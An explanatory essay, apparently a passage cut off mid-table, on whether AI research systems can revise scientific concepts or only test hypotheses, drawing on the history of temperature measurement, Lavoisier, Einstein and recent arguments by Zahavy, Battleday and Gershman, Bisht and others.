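# Do AI research systems revise concepts or only test hypotheses?

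## What it means to revise a concept rather than test a hypothesis

AI research systems are programs that carry out parts of scientific work: reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, running experiments, analysing the results and writing the paper. Most of those that companies and universities have released since 2024 consist of a large language model and software that gives it prompts, tools and memory. An AI scientist does most of a research cycle itself, from idea to report. A co-scientist does part of the cycle while people set the problem, do the laboratory work or judge the results.

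Scientists mostly test whether claims are true. Occasionally they change the concepts they use to make claims, which lets them state new claims and shows that some old ones were badly formulated. Few people doubt that AI systems can test claims, but people disagree about whether these systems also revise concepts or only use the ones people gave them. They disagree partly because they mean different things by a "new concept".

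A concept is a category or quantity that people use to state claims, such as temperature, gene or planet. A hypothesis is a claim stated in those terms that evidence can support or undermine. A framing is the question, variables, allowed answers and measure of success that people settle on before an inquiry starts. Dropping or changing a hypothesis because of evidence is belief revision, and a scientist can do a lot of it without changing any concepts. The philosopher Paul Thagard has long distinguished belief revision from conceptual change. Thagard (1990) argued that concepts have an internal organisation that affects how people revise their beliefs, so an account of belief revision alone leaves out part of how knowledge changes.

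### Where a framing enters the research cycle

In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a neural network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. The case, which the philosopher Heather Champion discusses in *Strong Novelty Regained*, shows how much people decide before they test anything.

The researchers chose to ask where aftershocks occur, rather than when they occur or why the ground fails a second time. They chose the variables, including the seismologists' own categories of mainshock and aftershock, and which earthquakes went into the data. The network's form allowed it only to rate how likely each location was to have an aftershock, so it could not answer that "aftershock" covers two unrelated phenomena. The researchers also chose the measure of success, a score called AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen place with an aftershock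 above a randomly chosen place without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

In the test, the neural network scored 0.849 at predicting where aftershocks would occur, while the existing theoretical model scored 0.583. Researchers then compared the map of the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three of them explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. The network did not make this comparison, which could lead to a new theory of aftershocks.

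In *Artificial intelligence for science*, Battleday and Gershman (2024) give a similar account of what makes up the framing: the choice of variables and data, the space of theories that count as well formed, and the function that scores them. They call working within a framing the easy problem of science and creating one the hard problem. They add that scientists seldom frame and solve a problem in a single pass, and often realise halfway through that they are solving the wrong problem and go back.

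A system that starts from human terms may still produce a new concept. Champion points out that the label "aftershock" identifies a thing without explaining it, and that how to conceive of the relation between an aftershock and the main shock remained open. Deciding whether a system has revised a concept therefore requires examining its output as well as the terms in its design.

### Five levels of change

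The scale below is a working tool for sorting such cases. It is not established in the philosophy of science, and the boundaries between its levels are approximate.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in the terms: someone tests a given claim | In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse, to check Einstein's figure for the bending of their light |
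| 1 | Someone makes a new claim in existing terms | In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to explain the irregular motion of Uranus |
| 2 | Someone defines a new term from existing ones | Half-life: the time in which half of a radioactive sample decays |
| 3 | An existing term comes to cover different things, or people measure it differently | Atom: indivisible by definition until the 19th century, a thing with parts in the 20th |
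| 4 | Different questions and explanations count | Antoine Lavoisier brought air into chemistry, and chemists had to account for the weight of gases |

Eighteenth-century chemists on the Continent did not think that air could combine chemically with other substances. They believed that a metal gave off a substance called phlogiston when it was heated slowly, so they were puzzled that lead gained weight. Lavoisier proposed that the metal took up air. According to Battleday and Gershman, he then weighed everything before and after a reaction, including the air, and so made a balanced equation the test of a good explanation. Earlier chemists had no such test because they did not routinely measure the air.

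The levels rank changes by how far they reach into the framing, not by how much they matter. Finding Neptune (level 1) arguably did more for astronomy than the redefinition of "planet" in 2006 (level 3). The philosopher Emanuele Ratti uses a similar three-step scale, with extensions of existing theory at the bottom and changes to background concepts at the top, and concludes that machine learning in biology produces only extensions. Champion objects that she sees no reason to treat enlarging a theory as the weaker achievement. She seems right about value, but the question here is what kind of step AI systems take, and a ranking by depth is still useful for answering it.

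Thagard's own scheme, in *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992), has nine degrees of conceptual change, in rough order of severity. Adding an instance or a rule to a concept ranks low; learning that whales eat sardines does not change how whales are classified. New parts, new kinds and new concepts rank higher. "Branch jumping", near the top, moves a thing to another branch of the classification, as Copernicus did when he made the Earth a planet. The most severe change is "tree switching", which replaces the principle that organises the whole classification, as Darwin did when he based it on descent. Roughly, new instances and rules belong to levels 0 and 1 of the scale above, new concepts to level 2, branch jumping to level 3 and tree switching to level 4. The philosophers Bozdag and De Benedetto have built a formal framework that represents eight of the nine degrees and leaves out tree switching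 as a more radical kind of change. Most conceptual change therefore has a structure that can be written down, though describing a change afterwards is much easier than finding it. Thagard's degrees mainly concern classification and cover measurement less, which is why level 3 explicitly includes measurement.

Margaret Boden, who wrote on creativity in people and computers, distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity searches a space of ideas with fixed rules, and transformational creativity changes a rule of the space so that people can think things they could not think before. Combination and exploration can take a researcher to level 1 and through much of level 2, while transformation corresponds to levels 3 and 4. Boden also separated ideas that are new to the thinker from ideas that are new in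 history. If a system rediscovers an old concept it has never encountered, the idea is new to that system, so researchers can test for concept formation using concepts that people already have.

### Temperature, from the hand to the absolute scale

The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang traced the concept of temperature through several such changes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). He calls the process epistemic iteration, which the book defines as "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one" (quoted in NYU's lecture notes, also titled *Inventing Temperature*). People start with a concept and a measure they know are imperfect, use them to find things out, and then correct both with what they found.

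Chang arrived at the idea of epistemic iteration because he was stuck on a circular problem, which he describes in an interview, The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, one would plot its volume against the real temperature, which requires a thermometer one already trusts. A good theory of heat would also settle the matter, but nobody can establish such a theory without thermometers.

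The starting concept was felt warmth. People ordered things as hotter or colder by touch, but touch is inconsistent. If one hand has been in hot water and the other in cold, the same lukewarm water feels cold to the first and warm to the second. From about 1600 people made thermoscopes, glass tubes with no numerical scale in which a column of liquid moves as the warmth changes. At first they trusted the device because it agreed with the hand in clear cases, and checking that agreement is a test of a claim (level 0). Then they began to trust the device over the hand when the two disagreed, as with the lukewarm water, for which the device gave a single reading. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used a thermoscope to argue that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, though it feels otherwise.

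No experiment could have forced that reversal. As long as "warm" meant how something felt to the hand, that feeling could not be wrong. People had to decide to use the device to determine which of two things was warmer, which is a level 3 change of concept. Chang requires the new standard in such a change to agree with the old one as far as is plausible, though it may contradict the old one in places.

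The physicist Travis Norsen disputes this reading in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* (2010), arguing that people who judged warmth by hand were never mistaken. Felt warmth depends on several things, including material, surface texture and moving air, and people used the device to isolate one of them. A block of metal and a block of wood left outside on a winter night feel unequally cold in the morning, although their temperature is the same. For Norsen, temperature was a new concept beside the old one, and it kept its identity through every later redefinition, including the one from the kinetic theory of gases, ⟨½mv²⟩ = (3/2)k_BT, which ties temperature T to the average energy of moving molecules (k_B is a constant). The disagreement is partly about what concepts are, which the scale cannot settle. Level 3 requires only that a term's coverage or its measure changed, which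 Norsen need not deny. But his account does expose a weakness in level 2, which requires that a new concept be definable from older words alone. If temperature was new, defining it also took an instrument.

People next assigned numbers to temperature. A thermoscope can only rank temperatures, whereas a thermometer's degrees also let people compare differences, such as whether one gap is twice another. Sherry's *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) credits Joseph Black, around 1760, with the work that made the two instruments distinguishable. A numerical scale needs fixed points, which are phenomena that always occur at the same temperature. Early candidates included melting butter, blood heat and the cellars of the Paris Observatory.

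Boiling water looked better, and scientists tested it for much of the following century. Jean-André De Luc shook the air out of a flask of water for four weeks and found that it then boiled only at 112.2°C. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac measured 101.232°C in a glass vessel and 100.000°C in a metal one. These were level 0 tests, and the claim that water boils at one temperature failed them. Henry Cavendish had already recommended changing the standard by putting the thermometer in the steam. François Marcet confirmed in 1842 that steam stayed within a few tenths of a degree of 100°C even when the water below it was above 105°C. Around 1880 John Aitken found that dust-free steam can cool below that point without condensing. He then redefined the boiling point as the temperature at which water evaporates into an atmosphere of its own vapour at standard pressure.

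Thermometers that agreed at the fixed points still disagreed between them. Where a mercury thermometer read 50, one with alcohol read 44 and one with water 26, according to the NYU notes. Henri Victor Regnault stopped asking which fluid was right and asked instead whether thermometers of one kind agreed with each other when he varied their construction. Granados Mateo reports in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that mercury thermometers with different kinds of glass diverged by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. Regnault's measurements were ordinary tests, but his new question and the new measure of success that came with it belong to level 4, if on a small scale.

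William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. Sadi Carnot had shown in 1824 that the efficiency of a perfectly reversible heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. In 1848 Thomson used this result to define a degree as the drop in temperature over which a unit of heat yields a fixed amount of work, the same anywhere on the scale. But Carnot had assumed that heat passes through an engine undiminished, like water over a mill wheel, and James Joule persuaded Thomson that the engine turns some of the heat into work.

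So Thomson redefined the term. For a very small temperature difference dT, heat Q yields work dW = Qμ dT, where μ, "Carnot's function", depends on temperature alone. Thomson now defined temperature by setting μ = J/T, where J converts units of heat into units of work. In the form he gave it in 1854, two temperatures stand in the ratio of the heat that the engine takes in at one and gives out at the other:

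T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

The two statements agree, because if T/T′ = Q/Q′, the work is J(Q − Q′) = JQ(T − T′)/T, which for a small difference is Qμ dT with μ = J/T. Thomson called both the 1848 and 1854 scales absolute temperature, but their numbers differ a good deal. According to the tables in the NYU notes, 200° on the air thermometer is about 180° on the 1848 scale. On the 1854 scale, with zero shifted to the melting point of ice, it is within 0.2° of the air thermometer reading.

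Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine, so the definition of absolute temperature could not be used directly to take readings. Joule and Thomson forced gas through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would keep its temperature, so the cooling of a real gas shows how far a gas thermometer deviates from the absolute scale. But measuring the cooling requires a thermometer, which makes the method circular again. In their 1887 version of the solution, Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier wrote the gas law as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, T is absolute temperature and φ is a small correction. One estimates φ by assuming that the air thermometer already reads T, uses the result to recalibrate the thermometer, and repeats. Chang adds that one should check for each gas that the corrections shrink with each round.

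Most of the work in this history was testing (level 0) or proposing new claims in existing terms (level 1), and the changes of concept depended on it. A system that only ran the experiments would have done much of this work, but it would not have taken a failed test as a reason to change what "boiling point" or "temperature" means. Revising concepts in this way can also lead nowhere. Chang's example is alchemy, which he calls a glorious dead end.

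### Three rules for reading the evidence

Researchers can introduce a new name without revising a concept. In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected a gas in which things burned unusually well and called it dephlogisticated air, a new name that placed the gas inside the phlogiston theory. Lavoisier's "oxygen" referred to the same gas but came with a different account of what air is and what it can do in a reaction. A concept can also change while its name stays the same, as with Thomson's two absolute temperatures. Language models coin phrases readily, so a new term in a machine-written paper is very weak evidence of a revised concept. To tell whether a concept has changed, one has to look at what the term covers and how it bears on the terms around it.

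A concept counts only if it lets people state or find results that they could not with the old terms. For example, "temperature" lets us say what the cold metal and the cold wood have in common, which "felt warmth" does not. In *Iterative Explication*, Catherine Elgin says that a revised concept must keep a link to earlier usage and serve the purpose of the inquiry better than its predecessor, and that different people must be able to apply the criterion for "better" with the same result. For level 2, the first requirement has to be read loosely. Anyone can replace "half-life" with its definition without any logical loss, so "could not" has to mean that in practice nobody was stating or finding the results without the term.

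The record must show whether the system or a person revised the concept. Champion complains that discussions of machine learning conflate automating science with advancing it, and a joint success by people and machines is little evidence of automation until someone separates their contributions. She describes a search program that Mario Krenn and colleagues used to design experiments in quantum optics. It found a way to produce a ten-dimensional entangled state from two crystals, where the physicists had expected at most nine dimensions (three times three). The physicists, not the program, then worked out why and formed the concept, which they named "entanglement by path identity" and applied to other set-ups.

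In 2024, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan took more care to separate what an algorithm had learned from what people added. They trained a model to predict from defendants' photographs, among other data, whether judges would detain them before trial. They then asked people without expertise to describe what the model had picked up, so that expert knowledge would not add to it. These annotators came up with "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced". People still supplied the words, but readers can tell who did what. Many reports on AI systems give only the finished result, so nobody outside the project knows who took that step.

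### Why the question matters for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers still disagree about what should count as deception by a model, as corrigibility (a system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown), or as alignment itself. If AI systems only test hypotheses, people can have them run experiments on deception, but people will have to notice when the word lumps together things that need different remedies. If the systems do revise concepts, someone must judge the revisions, and that may be harder than it was for temperature. Elgin, who writes about philosophy and not about AI, notes that the investigators of heat could build a device and keep improving it, while philosophers have no device and must try a concept out on clear cases, real and imaginary. Alignment concepts probably fall between temperature and philosophical concepts,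 because an experimenter can count how often a model states something false but can't tell from that count how often it deceived anyone.

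## The case that AI research systems stay inside the framing people give them

Many researchers think AI systems can solve the problems people set them but cannot set new ones. The weak version of this view is that current systems stay inside a given framing because of how people train and use them, so different training might change that. The strong version is that their design keeps them there, however much data and computing power people add. Most published arguments support only the weak version.

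Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, compares language models to his younger self in *The Einstein AI model* (2025). He was a top student, but as a doctoral researcher he discovered that he could hardly invent anything he had not read in a book, and that he found it very hard to question what he had learned. He expects current methods to produce "yes-men on servers", partly because developers test models on hard questions whose answers people already know. Others had pointed to the program AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016 with the help of a move, the 37th of one game, that human experts would not have played. Wolf calls this a straight-A answer to a problem defined by the rules of Go, and thinks inventing Go would be closer to what Einstein did.

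Wolf also wrote that language models had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but that is no longer true. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Jeannot (2026) notes in *The Industrialization of Research* that the model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply. But Erdős had posed the question, so the result does not refute Wolf's main complaint.

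### Who formulates the problem

Battleday and Gershman also argue that AI systems solve only the easy problem of science and leave the hard one, framing, to people. Their clearest case is STAHLp, a program that Donald Rose and Pat Langley described in 1986. It seemed to rediscover oxygen's role in turning a metal into calx, the powder produced by heating the metal slowly.

Rose and Langley gave the program two beliefs from the early 1770s. One came from Georg Ernst Stahl, the chief theorist of phlogiston, and the other from Priestley's experiment:

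mercury → calx of mercury + phlogiston

calx of mercury → mercury + gas

The program replaces "mercury" in the second line with its ingredients from the first:

calx of mercury → calx of mercury + phlogiston + gas

The program then cancels the calx, which leaves nothing on the left and two substances on the right. A built-in rule marks this as an error. The program can either add each substance to the left or delete it from the right, which makes four possible repairs. It traces each repair back to the starting beliefs and picks the change that disturbs the fewest other statements. Here that change adds the gas to the left side of Stahl's belief, so that mercury takes up gas when it turns into calx, as Lavoisier had concluded.

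Rose and Langley had already taken the steps that were hard for Lavoisier. They let the program accept any name as an ingredient, but eighteenth-century chemists thought of substances as mixtures of earth, water and fire, and could not have answered "gas" until Lavoisier brought air into chemistry. They also built the program's error rule on the assumption that matter cannot vanish, when chemists widely held that diamonds and phlogiston could dissipate into nothing. Finally, they picked their two beliefs from a large and contradictory record. Much of the evidence on whether metals other than lead gained weight was inconclusive or negative, and Battleday and Gershman think the program might have reached a different conclusion with more of the observations.

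So people had made the level 4 change, and the program revised a belief, as Rose and Langley's title, *Chemical Discovery as Belief Revision*, suggests. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter objected to programs of this kind on similar grounds in 1992.

Newer systems fit the same pattern. AI Feynman, which searches for formulas that fit a table of numbers, recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a table that already listed the two masses, their positions and the gravitational constant. Newton had to conceive of such a constant and decide that nothing else mattered. AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids. The original problem was how the chain moves into that shape, but AlphaFold2's developers asked only for the final shape, because they had plenty of sequence data to learn from. That change did much to help the program succeed, but it is also why the program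 provides no model of the folding process.

In these cases, people supplied the framing for three programs, none of which had an operation for changing the form of its inputs or its measure of success. A language model is less restricted, because it reads and writes ordinary sentences and can state that air combines with metals as easily as it can deny it. It is unclear whether it would ever have a reason to make that claim. Battleday and Gershman found that the ideas of one system built on language models, Sakana AI's AI Scientist, mostly involved splitting variables, adding components or combining tricks from earlier papers. They hold the weak version of the view, since they left open whether its successors would do better and want people to build systems that choose their own problems. Such systems would need something like the taste that doctoral students take two to five years to acquire.

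Training data can also confine an AI system to an existing framing. Alvin Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* (2026), gives the example of the physician William Farr, who found that deaths in London's cholera outbreak of 1849 fell sharply with height above the Thames. Farr blamed bad air collecting on low ground, but low-lying districts were also closer to contaminated river water. Djajadikerta argues that an AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak well but would never have arrived at the idea of a waterborne organism, because nobody had recorded such a variable.

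People got out of this framing by collecting other data. In 1854 the physician John Snow took the addresses of the dead and asked house by house which company supplied the water. Djajadikerta's argument therefore holds for a system that receives a fixed table but is weaker for one that can request new measurements. Even that system would need some reason to collect data on the water supply.

### Whether a language model can make Einstein's jump

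Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind defends the strong version in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. The diagram has sense experience at one end and the axioms of a theory at the other. Einstein held that no logical path leads from experience to axioms, and that a scientist jumps to them by intuition and then deduces consequences that can be checked against experience.

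Zahavy identifies the jump with abduction, which means inferring a new explanation for a puzzling fact. He takes the term from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who described three kinds of inference. Each infers one of three things (a rule, a case or a result) from the other two. The bean examples are Peirce's.

| Inference | Given | Inferred | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag, so these beans are white |
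| Induction | Case and result | Rule | These beans are from this bag, and they are white, so all the beans in this bag are white |
| Abduction | Rule and result | Case | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white, so these beans are from this bag |

According to Zahavy, language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but they have no mechanism for abduction. His case study is general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

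Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have reached general relativity by induction, because almost no data conflicted with Newton's theory. That theory contains two kinds of mass, one for how strongly a body resists acceleration and one for how strongly gravity pulls on it. Experimenters had confirmed that the two are equal to within about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, using the same kind of reasoning that had led Le Verrier to predict Neptune. A system trained to reduce the gap between prediction and observation would have found almost no gap, and it might well have proposed Vulcan too.

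Some AI researchers, notably Jürgen Schmidhuber, think of discovery as compression, the search for the shortest description of the observations. Zahavy replies that general relativity looks simple only in retrospect. Einstein had to bring in curved geometry, which complicated the theory before simplifying it.

Einstein could not have deduced his axioms either, since deductions start from axioms. Zahavy concedes that a current model given Einstein's 1915 assumptions could plausibly derive the theory. It could also notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations contradicts Newton's absolute time, much as it would find a bug in code. It might even have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but gave them up because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's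 law for weak gravity.

Zahavy thinks a model could not supply the equivalence principle, the idea that nobody inside a small closed box can tell gravity from acceleration. Einstein reached it by imagining someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. This is a level 3 change, because "gravitational field" came to cover an effect that physicists had attributed to acceleration alone. Zahavy concludes that Einstein reached the principle by simulating a physical experience, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of this because they have no access to the things their words refer to.

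Peirce's scheme supports this argument less than it seems to. In the table, abduction infers a case from a rule that the reasoner already has, as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms, but Einstein needed a new rule. Zahavy therefore widens abduction to include inferring new rules. But induction also yields rules, so the scheme no longer explains why models should succeed at induction and fail at abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he thinks models can do ordinary abduction, which is picking the best of several known explanations. The only kind he thinks they can't do is "manipulative abduction", which here means inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words. His argument then depends on whether such invention requires simulated experience.

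One case cannot establish that a conceptual jump requires a body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 Planck proposed that energy comes in packets of size E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. Balani and Panda say he was responding to classical theory's prediction of infinite energy where measurements showed a finite amount. Historians doubt this and think he was trying to justify a formula that fitted new measurements, but that would not have required a body either. The paper does not conclude that language models can make such jumps, because it argues that adopting Planck's postulate required a link between being wrong and incurring a physical penalty. That would be a different structural limit, and the argument for it also rests on a single case.

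Zahavy's point about the missing error signal applies to a system that only tries to predict data. Einstein had another signal, which was that two successful theories contradicted each other, and Zahavy himself thinks that a model could find the contradiction. It would then have to decide which belief to give up. Henri Poincaré had the same formula as Einstein for the time t′ of an observer moving at speed v:

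t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here t and x are the time and position of an event for an observer at rest, and c is the speed of light. Poincaré called t′ fictitious, while Einstein took it to be time in the ordinary sense, which changed the concept but not the mathematics. A model that found the contradiction could easily stop where Poincaré stopped. This is a reason to expect such changes to be rare, but it does not show that they are impossible, especially since Einstein could state his version in words that physicists already had.

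Zahavy's remedy weakens the strong version further. He proposes giving AI systems world models, which are programs that simulate an environment. In a video generator such as Google's Veo, an apple falls because unsupported things usually fall in the training videos. Google's Genie lets an agent act inside the simulation, and Zahavy hopes a later version will let an agent cut the cable of an imagined lift and see what happens. If that is enough, the limit applies only to models without a simulator, and developers can connect a research system to one.

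The argument is even weaker for mathematics. Zahavy says that the jump is necessary there too, but that the simulation would take place in "the abstract landscape of formal systems", where language models already work. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) extends his question to four ways mathematicians reach new axioms, and leaves open whether all four count as abduction.

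*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) also provides some experimental evidence. It divides the jump into four steps and covers the first two, using fourteen models and 259 problems. It tests whether a model drops its usual answer when the stated constraints rule it out, and then finds a correct one. Several models did, so language models are not bound to the most familiar answer. However, the experimenters supplied the constraints and the range of possible answers, which is what Battleday and Gershman call the hard problem.

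Zahavy makes a good case that a system driven only by prediction error would not have found general relativity. He does not show that a language model could not have found it, let alone an AI research system with a simulator.

### What training and feedback leave out

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that larger models and better scaffolds will not be enough to make current AI systems autonomous scientists, because the problem is what developers train them on and reward them for. They accept that these systems are useful co-scientists, and they do not consider AI scientists impossible. Their running example is the search for solid electrolytes, the materials that would carry ions in a new kind of battery.

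People still choose the problem. MatterGen can generate materials with a specified property, but chemists have to judge whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is what holds batteries back. Bisht and colleagues worry that AI makes this judgement worse, because people drift towards what they can measure and come to treat the rest as unimportant. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers while the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. This is evidence about people choosing problems to suit their tools, and it offers little evidence of what an AI system would choose if someone trained it to choose problems.

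Published papers also leave out a lot of what scientists know. They rarely record which procedures are unreliable or which approaches several laboratories tried and dropped. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model partly on unpublished failed attempts at chemical synthesis, and it predicted the conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds better than experienced chemists did. Bisht and colleagues use this result to show what the literature lacks, but it also shows that a model can learn from failures once someone supplies them.

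Bisht and colleagues think that a model trained on the literature will tend to reject findings that contradict it, and they give the quasicrystal as an example. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which a theorem rules out for any crystal whose atoms repeat at regular intervals. Other scientists were hostile for years, and Shechtman received the Nobel Prize 29 years later. They say a statistical model would probably have discarded his finding.

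The theorem is still correct, but scientists gave up the assumption that all crystals are periodic, and in 1992 the International Union of Crystallography redefined a crystal by its sharp diffraction pattern. The case is a good example of a level 3 change that began with an anomaly. It is weaker evidence about AI, because nobody gave a model Shechtman's data and many crystallographers themselves rejected his finding. Bisht and colleagues do cite some direct evidence of a related weakness. Ríos-García and colleagues found that research agents ignored evidence in 68% of their runs.

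After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that this makes the answers less varied. Bisht and colleagues argue that it is the wrong training for proposing hypotheses, because the raters' preferences reflect the same consensus as the literature. They report that twelve models from four providers proposed rather similar hypotheses. If they are right, this training is part of the reason models seldom propose anything strange. But developers can train models differently, and Bisht and colleagues suggest methods that preserve the whole spread of the raters' opinions.

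Their last complaint is about feedback. Many benchmarks require only one correct prediction, whereas a laboratory result usually affects what a researcher asks next. If a candidate electrolyte conducts much worse in the laboratory than in a simulation, a system with a fixed reward for agreement between the two might discard the material, while a researcher might ask what the simulation left out, such as resistance at the boundaries between grains. Systems that work only on computers never face this choice. Google DeepMind's program GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and other laboratories had independently made 736 of them by the time its developers published the work.

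Bisht and colleagues do not dispute claims of autonomous discovery in mathematics, because a proof checker either accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. A quantum-mechanical calculation on a material takes hours and gives only a rough guide to its stability, and making the material can take months. Exempting mathematics makes sense if the main obstacle is slow and incomplete feedback on errors. The exemption is less convincing for concepts, because a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition but not that the definition was worth making.

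### Why AI physics has moved towards prediction

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about physics in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*. A proof checker such as Lean establishes what follows from fixed axioms, but it does not show when the axioms need replacing.

They also describe AI physics as moving in the opposite direction from human physics. Human physics went roughly from predicting patterns, as Mayan astronomers did with eclipses, to laws that fit data, such as Kepler's, and then to theories built on principles, such as relativity. AI physics started with programs such as BACON, which searched for explicit laws, but its best-known recent successes, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, predict very accurately without stating any. Djajadikerta fears that this leads to "hypernormal science", in which prediction keeps improving while scientists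 become less able to ask new kinds of question. Shalyt and colleagues attribute the trend to incentives and practical choices, so it is mainly evidence about what people have wanted to build.

They sort discoveries into new solutions and predictions (category A), new equations and laws (B), and new mathematical frameworks or principles (C). As of July 2026, they had found AI discoveries in categories A and B but none in C. AI systems could still revise concepts without reaching category C, whose human examples include calculus and general relativity. Most of the steps in the history of temperature, including Aitken's redefinition of the boiling point, would fall well short of that standard, so a system could make many changes at levels 2 and 3 without producing a category C discovery.

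Shalyt and colleagues reject the strong version of this claim. They see growing evidence that AI creativity has no fundamental limit, citing the unit-distance result and a counterexample that Anthropic's model Fable produced to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. The counterexample was hard to understand at first, but people later explained it geometrically and generalised it.

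Shalyt and colleagues think new ideas are easy to come up with, and that the scarce skill is judging which ones deserve years of work, which they call a "gut feeling". Physicists rarely write this skill down as a procedure, so models have little to learn it from. Developers also train models to move towards the consensus, whereas Einstein spent about ten years on relativity. Shalyt and colleagues suggest letting systems practise with algebra software that checks whether a proposed theory is consistent before anyone compares it with data. These limits come from training and tools, which people can change.

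### What would refute each version

A single clear case would refute Zahavy's claim about language models. A model with no simulator would have to redefine a concept, or change what counts as an explanation, in a way that its training data did not contain, and there would have to be evidence that no person supplied the step. Success by a system with a world model would not refute the claim, because Zahavy expects world models to help. Rediscovering a known idea would be enough. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model that knows nothing written after 1911 could arrive at general relativity, and Jeannot suggests a similar test with special relativity and a cutoff of 1905.

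Defenders of the strong version would have to say in advance what counts, because afterwards they could describe almost any success as a recombination of things the model had read. Jeannot's main objection to language models is that they recombine, whereas special relativity required scientists to abandon a framework. But by a strict enough standard, special relativity was a recombination too. Einstein took the principle of relativity from mechanics and the constant speed of light from Maxwell's equations, and he abandoned absolute time because he could not keep it together with both postulates. Wolf was more careful, writing in 2025 that he would not count the very elegant proofs he expected AI to produce, but might count connecting unrelated fields of mathematics to open a fruitful new area.

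The weak version is about what current systems usually do, so one success would not refute it. It would be refuted if systems trained in today's way regularly questioned the variables and measures people gave them, without being prompted. If developers achieved this only by making the models larger, Bisht and colleagues would also be wrong that scale is not enough. The causes they propose need separate tests. For instance, if a model's hypotheses are no more varied before preference training than after it, preference training is not what narrows them.

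Failures are harder to interpret. If AI systems never find a successor to general relativity, the reason may be that no simple successor exists, or that nobody can test one. Shalyt and colleagues therefore suggest testing the systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. If a system finds simple theories there but nothing comparable in the real world, the obstacle may lie in physics, but if it fails even where a simple theory certainly exists, the system is the obstacle. The second result would support the weak version. It would begin to support the strong version only if systems with very different training also kept failing.

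## The case that forming concepts is a search machines can carry out

Other researchers think that forming a concept is a kind of search. A concept such as density can be written as an expression, mass divided by volume. A computer can build many such expressions and keep the ones that make laws shorter or more general. If that is all concept formation involves, finding a new concept may take more searching than finding a new hypothesis, but it doesn't take a different kind of ability. Supporters of this view can also point to programs that have been forming concepts since the 1970s.

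Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, and two colleagues had argued by 1958 that creative thinking uses the same processes as ordinary problem solving. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) set out to test this in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*. They thought creative people differ mainly in working on vaguer problems and sticking with them for longer. They gave a program the data a scientist had, to see whether ordinary problem-solving steps were enough to reach the discovery.

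### How BACON defines new quantities

BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley began in the late 1970s, looks for laws in tables of measurements. Langley and Zytkow (1988) describe its three basic heuristics in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*. If two quantities rise together, the program defines their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it defines their product. If a quantity hardly changes, the program proposes a law that it is constant. BACON treats the quantities it has defined like the measured ones, so it can combine them further.

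Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the length of its year (P), takes only a few steps to find. D is in multiples of the Earth's distance, and P is in Earth years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

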